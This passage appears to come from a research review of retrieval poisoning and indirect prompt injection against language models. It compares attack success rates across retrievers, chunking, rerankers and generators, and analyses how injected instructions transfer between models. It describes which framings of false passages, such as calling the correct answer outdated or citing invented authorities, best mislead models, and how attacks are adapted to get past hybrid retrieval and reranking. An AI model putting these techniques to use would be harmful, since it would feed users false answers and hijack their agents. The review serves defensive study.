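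They then fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each setting changes the outcome on average. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points. "Exposure" is the retrieval hit rate, and a dash means the effect was not among the five largest for that measure.

| Change in the system | Exposure | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense BGE instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
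| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – |
| k = 3 instead of 2 | +4.2 | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 |
| Second, clean copy of the database | – | −4.4 |
| Poisoning the second copy as well | – | +6.2 |

Going from two passages to five raised exposure by about nine points. Its average effect on the ASR was not among the five largest, so it was at most 4.4 points in either direction. The models also declined to answer 5.4 points less often with five passages (k = 5). The database results resemble the benchmark's on a smaller scale, since a clean copy adds competing evidence and poisoning that copy removes the benefit.

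The effects behind these averages vary a lot. Pereira and colleagues fitted a second model in which the effect of one setting could depend on others, and measured each interaction by the average size of its coefficients. For ASR, the strongest interaction was between dataset and retriever (0.155), followed by the three-way interaction of dataset, retriever and k (0.134). On HotpotQA, poisoned passages nearly always reached the results at larger k with any retriever, so exposure could hardly rise further. On MS MARCO, the graph-based retriever kept many more of them out. A larger k often raised the ASR where retrieval was weak, but did less damage where a better retriever also brought in good competing evidence.

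The interaction figures are only a rough guide, because averaging absolute values discards the direction of each effect and random noise can only raise the average. Still, they help explain why the effect of retrieving more passages varies. It can help the attacker when the first few passages are all clean, make little difference when the extra passages are irrelevant, and help the defender when the extra passages contain correct answers.

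### Scoring passages differently

Operators can change how a retriever scores passages without changing the embedding model. The dot product of a question embedding q and a passage embedding t is

q · t = |q| |t| cos θ,

where |q| and |t| are the lengths of the embeddings and θ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity keeps only cos θ. The question's length is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but under the dot product a passage can climb the ranking by having a longer embedding.

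The success of some attacks depends heavily on whether the retriever uses cosine similarity or the dot product. Phantom, which tries to make the system refuse questions containing a trigger word, had an ASR of 0% on Natural Questions under cosine similarity and 97% under the dot product. BadRAG, a similar attack, had 35% under cosine similarity and 81% under the dot product. Black-box PoisonedRAG hardly changed, going from 61% to 63%, presumably because its poisoned text includes a copy of the question, so its embedding already points in nearly the same direction as the question's.

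Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dot product gives attackers more room to optimise, particularly when they have access to the retriever's parameters. That fits Phantom and BadRAG, but CorruptRAG-AS also rose from 13% to 46% on the medium expansion, although its template was not optimised for the retriever. Some text may have long embeddings without being optimised for it. A favourable scoring rule also doesn't ensure that an attack works in an expanded corpus, since neither Phantom nor BadRAG exceeded 1% on the expanded versions with either measure.

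Another option is to combine embeddings with word matching. Thornton's hybrid retriever computes

score = α × (vector similarity) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score),

after rescaling both parts to run from 0 to 1 for each query. In 50 attacks on Security Stack Exchange, both planted documents reached the top five 38% of the time with vector similarity alone. With α set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, they never did. The optimisation had brought the documents close to the query in embedding space without giving them enough of its exact words.

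In the factorial study, by contrast, BM25 was the most exposed of the three retrievers because the planted text was different. Pereira and colleagues opened each poisoned passage with a sentence containing the question, then repeated the question's key terms, which is close to ideal for BM25. Word matching can therefore block text optimised only for embeddings while favouring text that copies the question.

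An attacker who expects a hybrid retriever can also prepare for it. When Thornton optimised for embeddings and word overlap together, both documents were retrieved in all 25 trials, and 20–44% of attacks also stayed hidden well enough to count as overall successes. Thornton compares this range with the earlier 38%, but that figure counts retrieval alone. On both measures, the prepared attack did better against the hybrid retriever than the original attack did against plain vector search, where its overall success rate was 6%. However, the prepared attack's test was easier, because its documents competed with a sample of 2,000 instead of 67,941.

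### Cutting documents into chunks

Attackers usually test a planted passage as one piece of text, but the operator may cut it up before indexing it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that this breaks many existing attacks. They measure the damage with a signal retention rate:

SRR = max S(Q, c) / S(Q, D),

where D is the planted document, S is the retriever's similarity score, and the maximum is over all chunks c cut from D. If the whole document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and its best chunk has 0.26, the SRR is about 0.33. Nie and colleagues put the level at which rerankers reliably promote a chunk at 0.70.

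They compared their own attack, CRCP, with three earlier ones: PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and RAG Paradox. They optimised CRCP's documents over several chunk sizes and against a surrogate reranker, so that each chunk makes sense alone and contains the false answer. The success rates below are for Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator.

| Attack | Median SRR at chunk size 128 | ASR, retriever only | ASR, with chunking and reranking |
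|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 0.319 | 88% | 13% |
| RAG Paradox | 0.343 | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 0.297 | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 0.807 | 93% | 92% |

At chunk size 128, all of the earlier attacks' documents fell below the 0.70 threshold, compared with 7% of CRCP's. If these results held generally, most published success rates would be a poor guide to how well attacks work on systems that split and rerank documents.

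There are good reasons to doubt that lost signal explains the earlier attacks' success rates. Joint-GCG retained the least signal of the three but had the highest success rate. The comparison also seems to use larger chunks than the SRR column does. CRCP's 92% success rate matches its results at chunk size 512 (89–94% with chunks embedded separately) but not at 128 (80–85%). The earlier attacks' median signal retention was about 0.39 higher at 512 than at 128. That puts PoisonedRAG at roughly 0.71, just above the threshold, so lost signal is an unlikely explanation for its 13% success rate.

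A bigger problem is that Nie and colleagues don't report how they built the earlier attacks' documents or how long these were. They measure chunks in characters, and 128 characters is only about 20 words. A document that fits inside one chunk has an SRR of exactly 1, so medians around 0.7 with 512-character chunks mean that most of these documents were longer than 512 characters.

PoisonedRAG's own passages would probably behave differently. *GRADA* (2025) describes them as the question followed by the poisoned text. A ten-word question and a 30-word false statement come to about 240 characters, so the whole passage would fit in a 512-character chunk. If it were split at 128 characters, the first chunk would still contain the full question. That chunk should resemble the question at least as closely as the whole passage does, giving an SRR near or above 1. A median of 0.319 suggests that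 the tested documents had some other form.

The attack should still work even if chunking separates the question from the false statement. When Zou and colleagues planted the false statement alone, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions. *GRADA* reports that the copied question made no significant difference to the ASR once the passage was in the context. Splitting the false statement itself could weaken the attack more, but an attacker can make this less likely by keeping the statement short.

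The factorial study found no consistent or substantial difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, or between overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who measured chunks in characters and used much smaller ones. At about four characters per English token, 512 tokens is around 2,000 characters, four times their largest chunk. Pereira and colleagues planted single paragraphs, most of which would fit whole into either a 512-token or a 768-token chunk. Chunking should hinder an attack mainly when the chunks are shorter than the planted text, especially in long documents whose question and false claim are far apart.

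The order of chunking and embedding also affects the attack's success. In late chunking, the system embeds the whole document first and then divides the result into chunks, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the text around it. With 128-character chunks, CRCP's success rate was about ten percentage points lower under late chunking than when the system embedded each chunk separately, though it was still above 70%. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the surrounding text diluting the attack's signal.

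### Reranking

The rerankers in these experiments are mostly cross-encoders, which read the question and passage together instead of encoding them separately, so they can judge more precisely whether the passage answers the question. A string of tokens chosen to move an embedding may therefore rank well at first and badly after reranking. A fluent passage that directly states a false answer is less likely to be ranked lower, because a reranker scores relevance and does not check facts.

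Qian found that combining retrieval-side defences, such as reranking, with generation-side ones lowered the fluent passages' attack success rate from over 50% to 25.6%, and to 21.3% in the strongest configuration. A GPT-4 judge scored the attacks. The reranker may account for only part of that fall, and adapting the attack to a known reranker recovered 6.2 points of hit rate. Shao and colleagues tested a reranker on POISONCRAFT, whose passages should be easier to filter because they contain optimised strings. The reranker worked somewhat better than their other defences, but the poisoned texts often survived.

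Nie and colleagues' comparison adds chunking and reranking at once, so the larger losses are difficult to attribute to the reranker. They also removed parts of CRCP's objective one at a time. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 92% to 56% without the reranker term, to 43% without the term for coherent chunks, and to 61% without the term for shifting chunk boundaries. It was 14% when they optimised for retrieval alone. All of these terms seem to help, but Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important and write that losing coherence lowers the ASR by 19 points, while their table shows a drop of 49.

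Another test in the paper makes the reranker's role even less clear. Reducing the weight on the reranker term to a quarter of its default lowered the ASR to 45%, which is below the ASR with the term removed completely. It would be surprising if optimising a little for the reranker hurt the attack more than not optimising for it at all. The experiments show that an attacker who prepares for chunking and reranking can get past both, but not that an unprepared attacker with a short, fluent falsehood would fail. Running PoisonedRAG's original passages through a reranker, with no chunking and everything else unchanged, would test that better.

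## Why do different language models believe the same false passage?

Once a planted passage reaches the generator, the attack's success depends on P(target answer | retrieved), the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the passage. Attackers usually write their passages with one language model and use them against another. Switching models reduces their success surprisingly little, because a false passage that looks like relevant evidence doesn't have to exploit anything peculiar to one model.

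### Changing the writer and the reader

In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues varied both the generator and the model that writes and checks PoisonedRAG's false statements. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the black-box attack on Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question.

| Model that wrote the passages | GPT-4o-mini reads | GPT-4.1-mini reads | GPT-4 reads | GPT-4.1 reads |
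|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% | 81% | 84% |

The passages work almost as well on other models as on the model that wrote and checked them. Among the three models that appear in both roles, the ASR averages 78.7% when writer and reader match and 78.0% when they differ, which suggests that the passages don't exploit quirks of the writer model. The choice of writer matters more. GPT-4.1's passages succeeded at least 81% of the time on every reader, while GPT-4.1-mini's never exceeded 73%, even though GPT-4.1-mini's passages filled slightly more of the retrieved places.

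All four readers come from OpenAI, so similar training might explain some of their agreement. Qian tested one set of fluent passages on generators from four developers, with the same retrieval results for each. A GPT-4 judge counted 57.5% of attacks as successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 54.2% on Mistral-7B, 51.7% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 48.6% on Qwen-7B. Llama-2 may have been more susceptible because it also wrote the sentence stating the target answer in each passage, but the highest and lowest rates are only about nine points apart. These models date from around 2023, and Qian lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 as untested.

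Lu and colleagues found even smaller differences between four small Llama and Qwen models, using passages that a DeepSeek model had written. Success rates on any one dataset differed by at most six percentage points between models, but they varied far more between datasets.

### Why models follow the context

RAG is useful when the documents contain information that the model didn't learn in training or that has changed since. Developers therefore generally want the model to follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with what the model learned. The prompt in RAG Security Bench includes an instruction to answer from the contexts, but none for handling a context that looks wrong.

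Some researchers also train models to rely on supplied text. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) cites Context-DPO, which trains models to prefer answers faithful to that text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on examples where their own knowledge is wrong, so that they learn to rely on retrieved evidence instead. The vulnerability is hard to remove because a model that follows an accurate correction to its outdated knowledge may follow a forged correction for the same reason. These methods don't show how commercial developers train their models.

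Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how readily newer models follow supplied text by putting one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The false sentences weren't optimised for any model and cited no authority.

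The models' near-total agreement with the false passage came at least partly from how they interpreted the task, so it doesn't quite show what they believe. Someone who states a film's director and then asks who directed it could be testing reading comprehension. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer only 6–71% of the time, depending on the model.

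### When the passage contradicts what the model learned

Researchers call a clash between supplied text and learned facts a knowledge conflict. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the two teams made their false passages. Longpre's team replaced one name with another in an existing text, leaving details that still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. Attackers can now easily produce passages like Xie's with a language model.

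Models resist a false sentence more when their own answer is already in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the false sentence as a new source after they had answered each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time, and both were less likely to follow it when the subject was famous. A standard RAG pipeline doesn't ask for the model's own answer first, so it lacks this protection.

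The number of agreeing passages also matters, as Zou and colleagues found when they varied how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. But an attack that plants five passages may not need them all. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) took successful PoisonedRAG attacks and kept only one planted passage at a time, and in most cases a single passage was enough to reproduce the wrong answer.

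Repetition can also outweigh the apparent credibility of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible sources reversed that preference.

### Calling the correct answer outdated

An attacker who plants only one passage has to overcome clean passages that may state the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed CorruptRAG for this case in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The planted passage names the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. A clean passage that gives the correct answer then fits the false story, because the story would lead a reader to expect outdated sources.

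The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system before the attack. The table gives the original results on Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question and five retrieved passages.

| Generator | Black-box PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AS (template) | CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% | 95% |
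| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 94% | 93% |

On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded 84–98% of the time on these models. The retriever returned the passages from each of the three attacks for 98–99% of the Natural Questions queries, so CorruptRAG's advantage came from its passages misleading the generator more often.

The attack doesn't seem to depend on any particular word. It still worked when Zhang, Chen and colleagues deleted "outdated" or "latest" from the template. Putting the attacker's answer before the claim that other sources were outdated lowered the template's ASR on GPT-4o-mini only from 97% to 88%.

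Different models may believe the same false passage because they favor evidence that appears newer. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting text summaries, numerical data and tool outputs. The models followed cues about which evidence was newer more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. Preferring newer evidence is often sensible, and a model can't use what it learned in training to rule out a change that supposedly happened afterward.

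### Newer and larger models

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) provide the broadest recent comparison in *DenialRAG*. They ran single-passage attacks on eight models, using only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. The text of their own attack, also called DenialRAG, describes the correct answer as a common misconception and gives an invented reason for the mistake. AuthChain supports the false answer with fabricated citations to experts or institutions. The results below are for Natural Questions.

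| Generator | PoisonedRAG (plain claim) | AuthChain (false authority) | CorruptRAG-AK (outdated) | DenialRAG (misconception) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 83% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 73% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% |
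| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% |

An authoritative tone helped a lot on Mistral-7B but not on GPT-5.5, where AuthChain did slightly worse than a plain false claim. CorruptRAG-AK weakened much less on GPT-5.5. It succeeded 91% of the time on HotpotQA and 69% on MS MARCO, while the other three attacks in the table stayed between 29% and 47% on those datasets. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat denial against its stored knowledge, but can't as easily check a claim that the facts have changed. This is plausible, though DeepSeek-V4-flash doesn't show the same pattern.

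Mentioning the correct answer also helped the attacker, although some of PoisonedRAG's failed attacks had mentioned it too. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their passages, the average ASR across four models on Natural Questions fell from 79.0% to 58.5%. When they kept the denial but didn't name the correct answer, it was 70.8%. A bare denial may hurt the attack where an explanation of why people got the answer wrong does not, although on this dataset a one-sentence denial did nearly as well as the full explanation.

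Newer models weren't always more resistant. GPT-4o resisted all four attacks in the table better than GPT-5.2 did. However, CorruptRAG-AK's 44% success rate on GPT-4o is far below the 85% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported for the same attack, dataset and model. Keeping only questions that the clean system answered correctly may explain part of this difference. Since two tests of the same model differed by 41 points, smaller gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more resistant than another.

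Greater reasoning ability may help some attacks. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a false claim across two passages. One links the wrong answer to a different event, and the other says that the two events had the same winner. Neither passage states the false conclusion, so the model has to infer it. They found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, however, a split-claim attack produced the target answer for 27 of 311 questions on Llama-3-8B and had no strict successes on a larger model. InceptionRAG also optimises added text to make its passages seem more authoritative, which might explain the difference.

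### What makes some models resist?

RAG Security Bench compared ten models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and found all of them substantially vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer.

Later results don't show a consistent advantage for Claude. Thornton ran 15 attack scenarios on five models, and seven succeeded on GPT-5.3, nine on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 on Llama 4. A difference of two scenarios is too small to rank GPT-5.3 above Claude, but Claude clearly didn't stand out as it had in the benchmark. (Resistance to injected commands is a separate matter, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that it varied by model family and didn't simply follow capability.)

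A model might resist a false passage because it learned the correct answer in training, because its training makes it rely on what it learned, or because it tends to decline to answer when unsure. Most poisoning tests can't distinguish these explanations. The questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are about facts in Wikipedia, many of which models learned in training. Qian found that about 18% of failed attacks involved well-established facts such as the speed of light. A model that resists a false value for the speed of light might still accept a forged refund policy, because it has no learned answer to compare it with.

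Lai and Huang (2026) tested this more directly in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. They first asked each model every question without a passage, then supplied a false passage written by Gemini 3 Flash. Their baseline prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. "Cutoff" below means the date when a model's training data ends.

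| Model | Knew the answer, before cutoff | Gave false answer, before cutoff | Same, with checking prompt | Gave false answer, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | – | 71.6% |

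GPT-5.1 looked resistant on events before its training cutoff but gave the false answer 92% of the time on later ones. Across the five models with both results, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 48 points to 14 on later events, which the models can't answer from memory. Much of the apparent difference in resistance therefore depends on whether a model already knows the answer.

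Differences in knowledge don't fully explain why some models believe a false passage more often than others. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini knew a similar share of the answers, yet GPT-4.1-mini gave the false answer more than twice as often, possibly because o4-mini is a reasoning model. It works through a problem before answering, so it may recall its own answer first. That would fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that models resist more after committing to an answer, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

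The checking prompt removed most of o4-mini's advantage because it also told the model to answer from the passage. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge recovered 82.5–98.9% of the pre-cutoff answers lost this way, depending on the model. Operators can therefore greatly change how resistant a model appears by changing only the prompt.

Claude 3.7's results suggest that caution matters as well. On events after the cutoff, it gave the false answer 71.6% of the time, less often than any other model, but it also gave the correct answer from true passages only 71.6% of the time, compared with 82–87% for the other models. Claude seems to have been less likely to use any passage, with no sign that it could recognise the false ones. The checking prompt stopped it from giving the false answer in 247 cases, and it abstained in 243 of those. Lai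 and Huang couldn't test Claude on events before the cutoff, so their results don't show whether caution also explains its resistance in RAG Security Bench, where it could probably have answered many of the questions without the passages.

Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that a clean RAG system answered correctly. This doesn't show which facts the model already knew, because the system may have found the answers in clean passages. Researchers need to ask each model the questions without any passages. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) does this, partly because ConflictQA, an older dataset of knowledge conflicts, records the answers GPT-4 gave when the dataset was built, and newer models may answer differently.

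## Which injected instructions carry over between models?

An injected instruction changes the task a model carries out, whereas a forged refund policy only changes the information the model uses to do the task its user gave it. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and the agent forwards a contract to a stranger because one of the emails contains an instruction to do so. Developers have much less reason to want models to follow instructions in documents than to use the facts there, and some have trained their models to ignore such instructions far more successfully than others.

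False passages and injected commands can overlap. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes banking tests in which users let an agent pay whatever a document said they owed. The attack that worked was a fake line item on a bill, a false statement that moved money as a command would. Most injection research concerns explicit commands, though. Their success on a new model depends heavily on which model they first worked on, whereas a false passage usually works about as well on a new model as on the one that wrote it.

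### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest recent set of transfer results comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They targeted 13 models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

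Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails or fixing a bug. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. They wrote the text for a single slot, such as the body of one email. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and kept it out of its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though each model failed at least once in a far higher share of scenarios.

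To measure transfer, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on every model in the competition, including the one it had originally worked on, and on two models that had not been in the competition.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
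| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | at least 50% (repeat) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 109–182 each | over 10% on every model except Opus | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |

The full set of attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus. The Opus figure includes 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus, at least half of which worked again. Without those 44, the rate is below 2%.

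According to the paper, attacks that overcome strong safety training work widely because they exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following". Attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler strategies that fail on stronger ones. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear even if the attacks that succeed against Opus were not special.

### A toy model with one scale

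Suppose that attacks differ only in their strength s, that each model has a threshold t, and that an attack can work only if s > t. Suppose also that, because of chance, an attack that is strong enough works on only 60% of runs.

Now take 1,000 attacks. A weak model is open to the strongest 400 of them, a medium model to the strongest 100 and a tough model to the strongest 10. Someone tries every attack once on each model, keeps the successes, and reruns those on all three models. On average, the reruns succeed this often:

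| Attacks that had beaten | Rerun on weak | Rerun on medium | Rerun on tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Medium model | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| Tough model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The bottom-left figure is 60% because any attack that can beat the tough model can also beat the weak one. The top-right figure is 1.5% because only 10 of the 400 attacks that can beat the weak model can also beat the tough one, and those 10 work 60% of the time (0.6 × 10/400).

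This table reproduces the main features of the Arena's results. Attacks transfer well from tough models to weak ones and badly in the other direction, with gradual change between those extremes. The table also reproduces a pattern the paper calls interesting: when rerun on the model they were developed against, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked about as reliably as attacks on vulnerable models did. In the table, these patterns arise because testing attacks on a tough model filters out the weaker ones, not because the tough model has a deeper flaw.

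The toy model can't predict the Arena's exact figures because it assumes that every model's successes came from a common pool of 1,000 attacks, whereas Arena participants wrote different attacks for different models.

### When the asymmetry is just arithmetic

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same pool of injected instructions. The agents worked on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers paired 18 ordinary tasks with 35 persuasive texts, each urging the agent to click a planted button or link, and ran all 630 combinations on every model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. Three of the success counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

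| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful injections (of 630) | Average transfer to the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 70.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 128 | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that transferability goes with robustness, and the last column does fall steadily as the number of successes rises. But most of this is built into the calculation. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of injections that succeeded on models A and B, and let n_AB be the number that succeeded on both. Then

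transfer from A to B = n_AB / n_A, and transfer from B to A = n_AB / n_B.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had 71 successful injections in common, which is 88.8% of the 80 that succeeded against GPT-5 and 26.0% of the 273 that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. These two transfer rates differ only because the totals differ, whatever caused the failures. Even if the two models' failures were independent, about 43% of the injections that succeeded against GPT-5 would also succeed against DeepSeek-R1, and about 13% would transfer in the other direction, because those are the overall success rates against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

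Few injections succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, perhaps partly because it was a weak agent that completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. The attacks that did succeed still transferred slightly better than those that succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which casts some doubt on the idea that transferable attacks are the ones that defeat good safety training.

The size of the overlap is more informative than the asymmetry, because it could have come out differently. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, they would have shared about 35 successful injections (80 × 273 / 630). They shared 71, out of a possible 80. Some of the excess arises because injections that required agents to click a button worked about 3.5 times as often overall as those that required a link, and 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved buttons. If half of the injections used buttons, as the alternating design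 implies, this would raise the expected overlap to about 47, still below the 71 observed. The models must therefore also be susceptible to the same texts or tend to fail on the same tasks.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The toy model still relies on models sharing weaknesses, because otherwise no attack would be generally stronger than another. The dispute is over whether the attacks that beat robust models differ in kind from other attacks or are only stronger.

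In the TRAP results, the relative success of different attacks varied somewhat between models, which suggests that transfer doesn't depend only on an attack's strength. Appeals to authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-5 was most vulnerable to claims that other people had already complied and to appeals to consistency. Of the 80 injections that succeeded on GPT-5, 21 failed on Llama 4 Maverick, although Llama was more vulnerable overall. Some of this is probably due to chance, since the full set ran only once per model, and some is probably because Llama failed to reach the planted text.

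*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025. As in the Arena, attacks that succeeded against robust models transferred best. Attacks also transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A single scale can explain part of this same-developer transfer, because two models with similar thresholds will share most of their successful attacks. It doesn't explain why models from the same developer would share more attacks than other models with similar thresholds.

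The best evidence that transfer depends on more than a prompt's strength comes from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten responses to each. They measured how well a prompt's average score on one model (the source) predicted whether it would succeed on another (the target). Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target scored higher on the source than one that fails on the target. It depends on how the source ranks the prompts, so a difference in overall robustness between the two models shouldn't matter much. If prompts differed only in strength, AUROC should be high for every pair of models, apart from noise.

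Prediction was never poor between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways, but it ranged from good to poor between less similar models. Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, using three pairs of models from different developers. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated. It's hard to see how a one-scale account could explain that. It is unknown whether the same holds for injections. An agent that follows an injected instruction may be doing something its developer would allow if the user had asked for it, so the training that blocks jailbreaks might not be what determines whether the agent follows injections.

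More recent work has found the same asymmetry but has not settled its cause. *SEAL* (2026) tests attacks through poisoned tools, and one of its two attack types, optimised on open models, remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks optimised on Qwen transferred well to Llama models, but attacks optimised on Llama did worse on Qwen. Llama models were generally more susceptible, and the paper hypothesises that attacks built on more constrained surrogates generalise better. A success threshold would also produce this asymmetry, because a search that stops once an attack succeeds on the surrogate will stop sooner on a more susceptible model and produce a weaker attack.

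None of these studies matched attacks by strength to test why those that beat Opus transfer better. Researchers could run attacks that had beaten Opus and attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL many times on a third model, pair each Opus attack with a Qwen3 VL attack that succeeds equally often there, and compare the pairs on a fourth model. The Opus attacks should still transfer better if they exploit something more fundamental, but not if they are only stronger.

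### How much can 44 attacks show?

The most quoted result in the Arena's matrix comes from a small sample. With 44 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 30–59% for a rate of 44% and about 67–90% for a rate of 81%. Neither percentage can come from exactly 44 trials, so some cells must have fewer, probably because models that can't read images skipped the scenarios in which the agent operates a screen. The 0% for attacks from Qwen3 VL on Opus is more certain, because even if one success in 276 was rounded down to zero, the upper end of the interval would be only about 2%.

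These intervals treat the 44 attacks as independent, which they aren't. Participants got past Opus in only 13 of the competition's 37 main scenarios, whereas the attacks on vulnerable models came from nearly all 37. Almost any model may be easy to fool in those 13 scenarios, so some attacks might look strong only because their scenarios were easy. Comparing attacks on Opus with attacks on Qwen3 VL within the same scenario would be fairer.

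Participants also reused attacks that succeeded on one model by adapting them for the next, so some attacks had in effect been selected for transfer before it was measured. Gemini 3 Pro provides a partial check because it was not in the competition and nobody had tuned an attack to it. The 2,679 attacks still succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transfer therefore doesn't depend on reuse, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the lack of tuning and how much from a more resistant model.

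The organisers reran only successful attacks, so their results don't show how often failed attacks would have worked on other models. Participants facing a model that was hard to attack may have written better attacks in general, including the ones that failed. If failed attempts on Opus also succeeded half the time on Qwen3 VL, the high transfer rate would reflect the participants' effort more than the fact that the attacks had succeeded on Opus.

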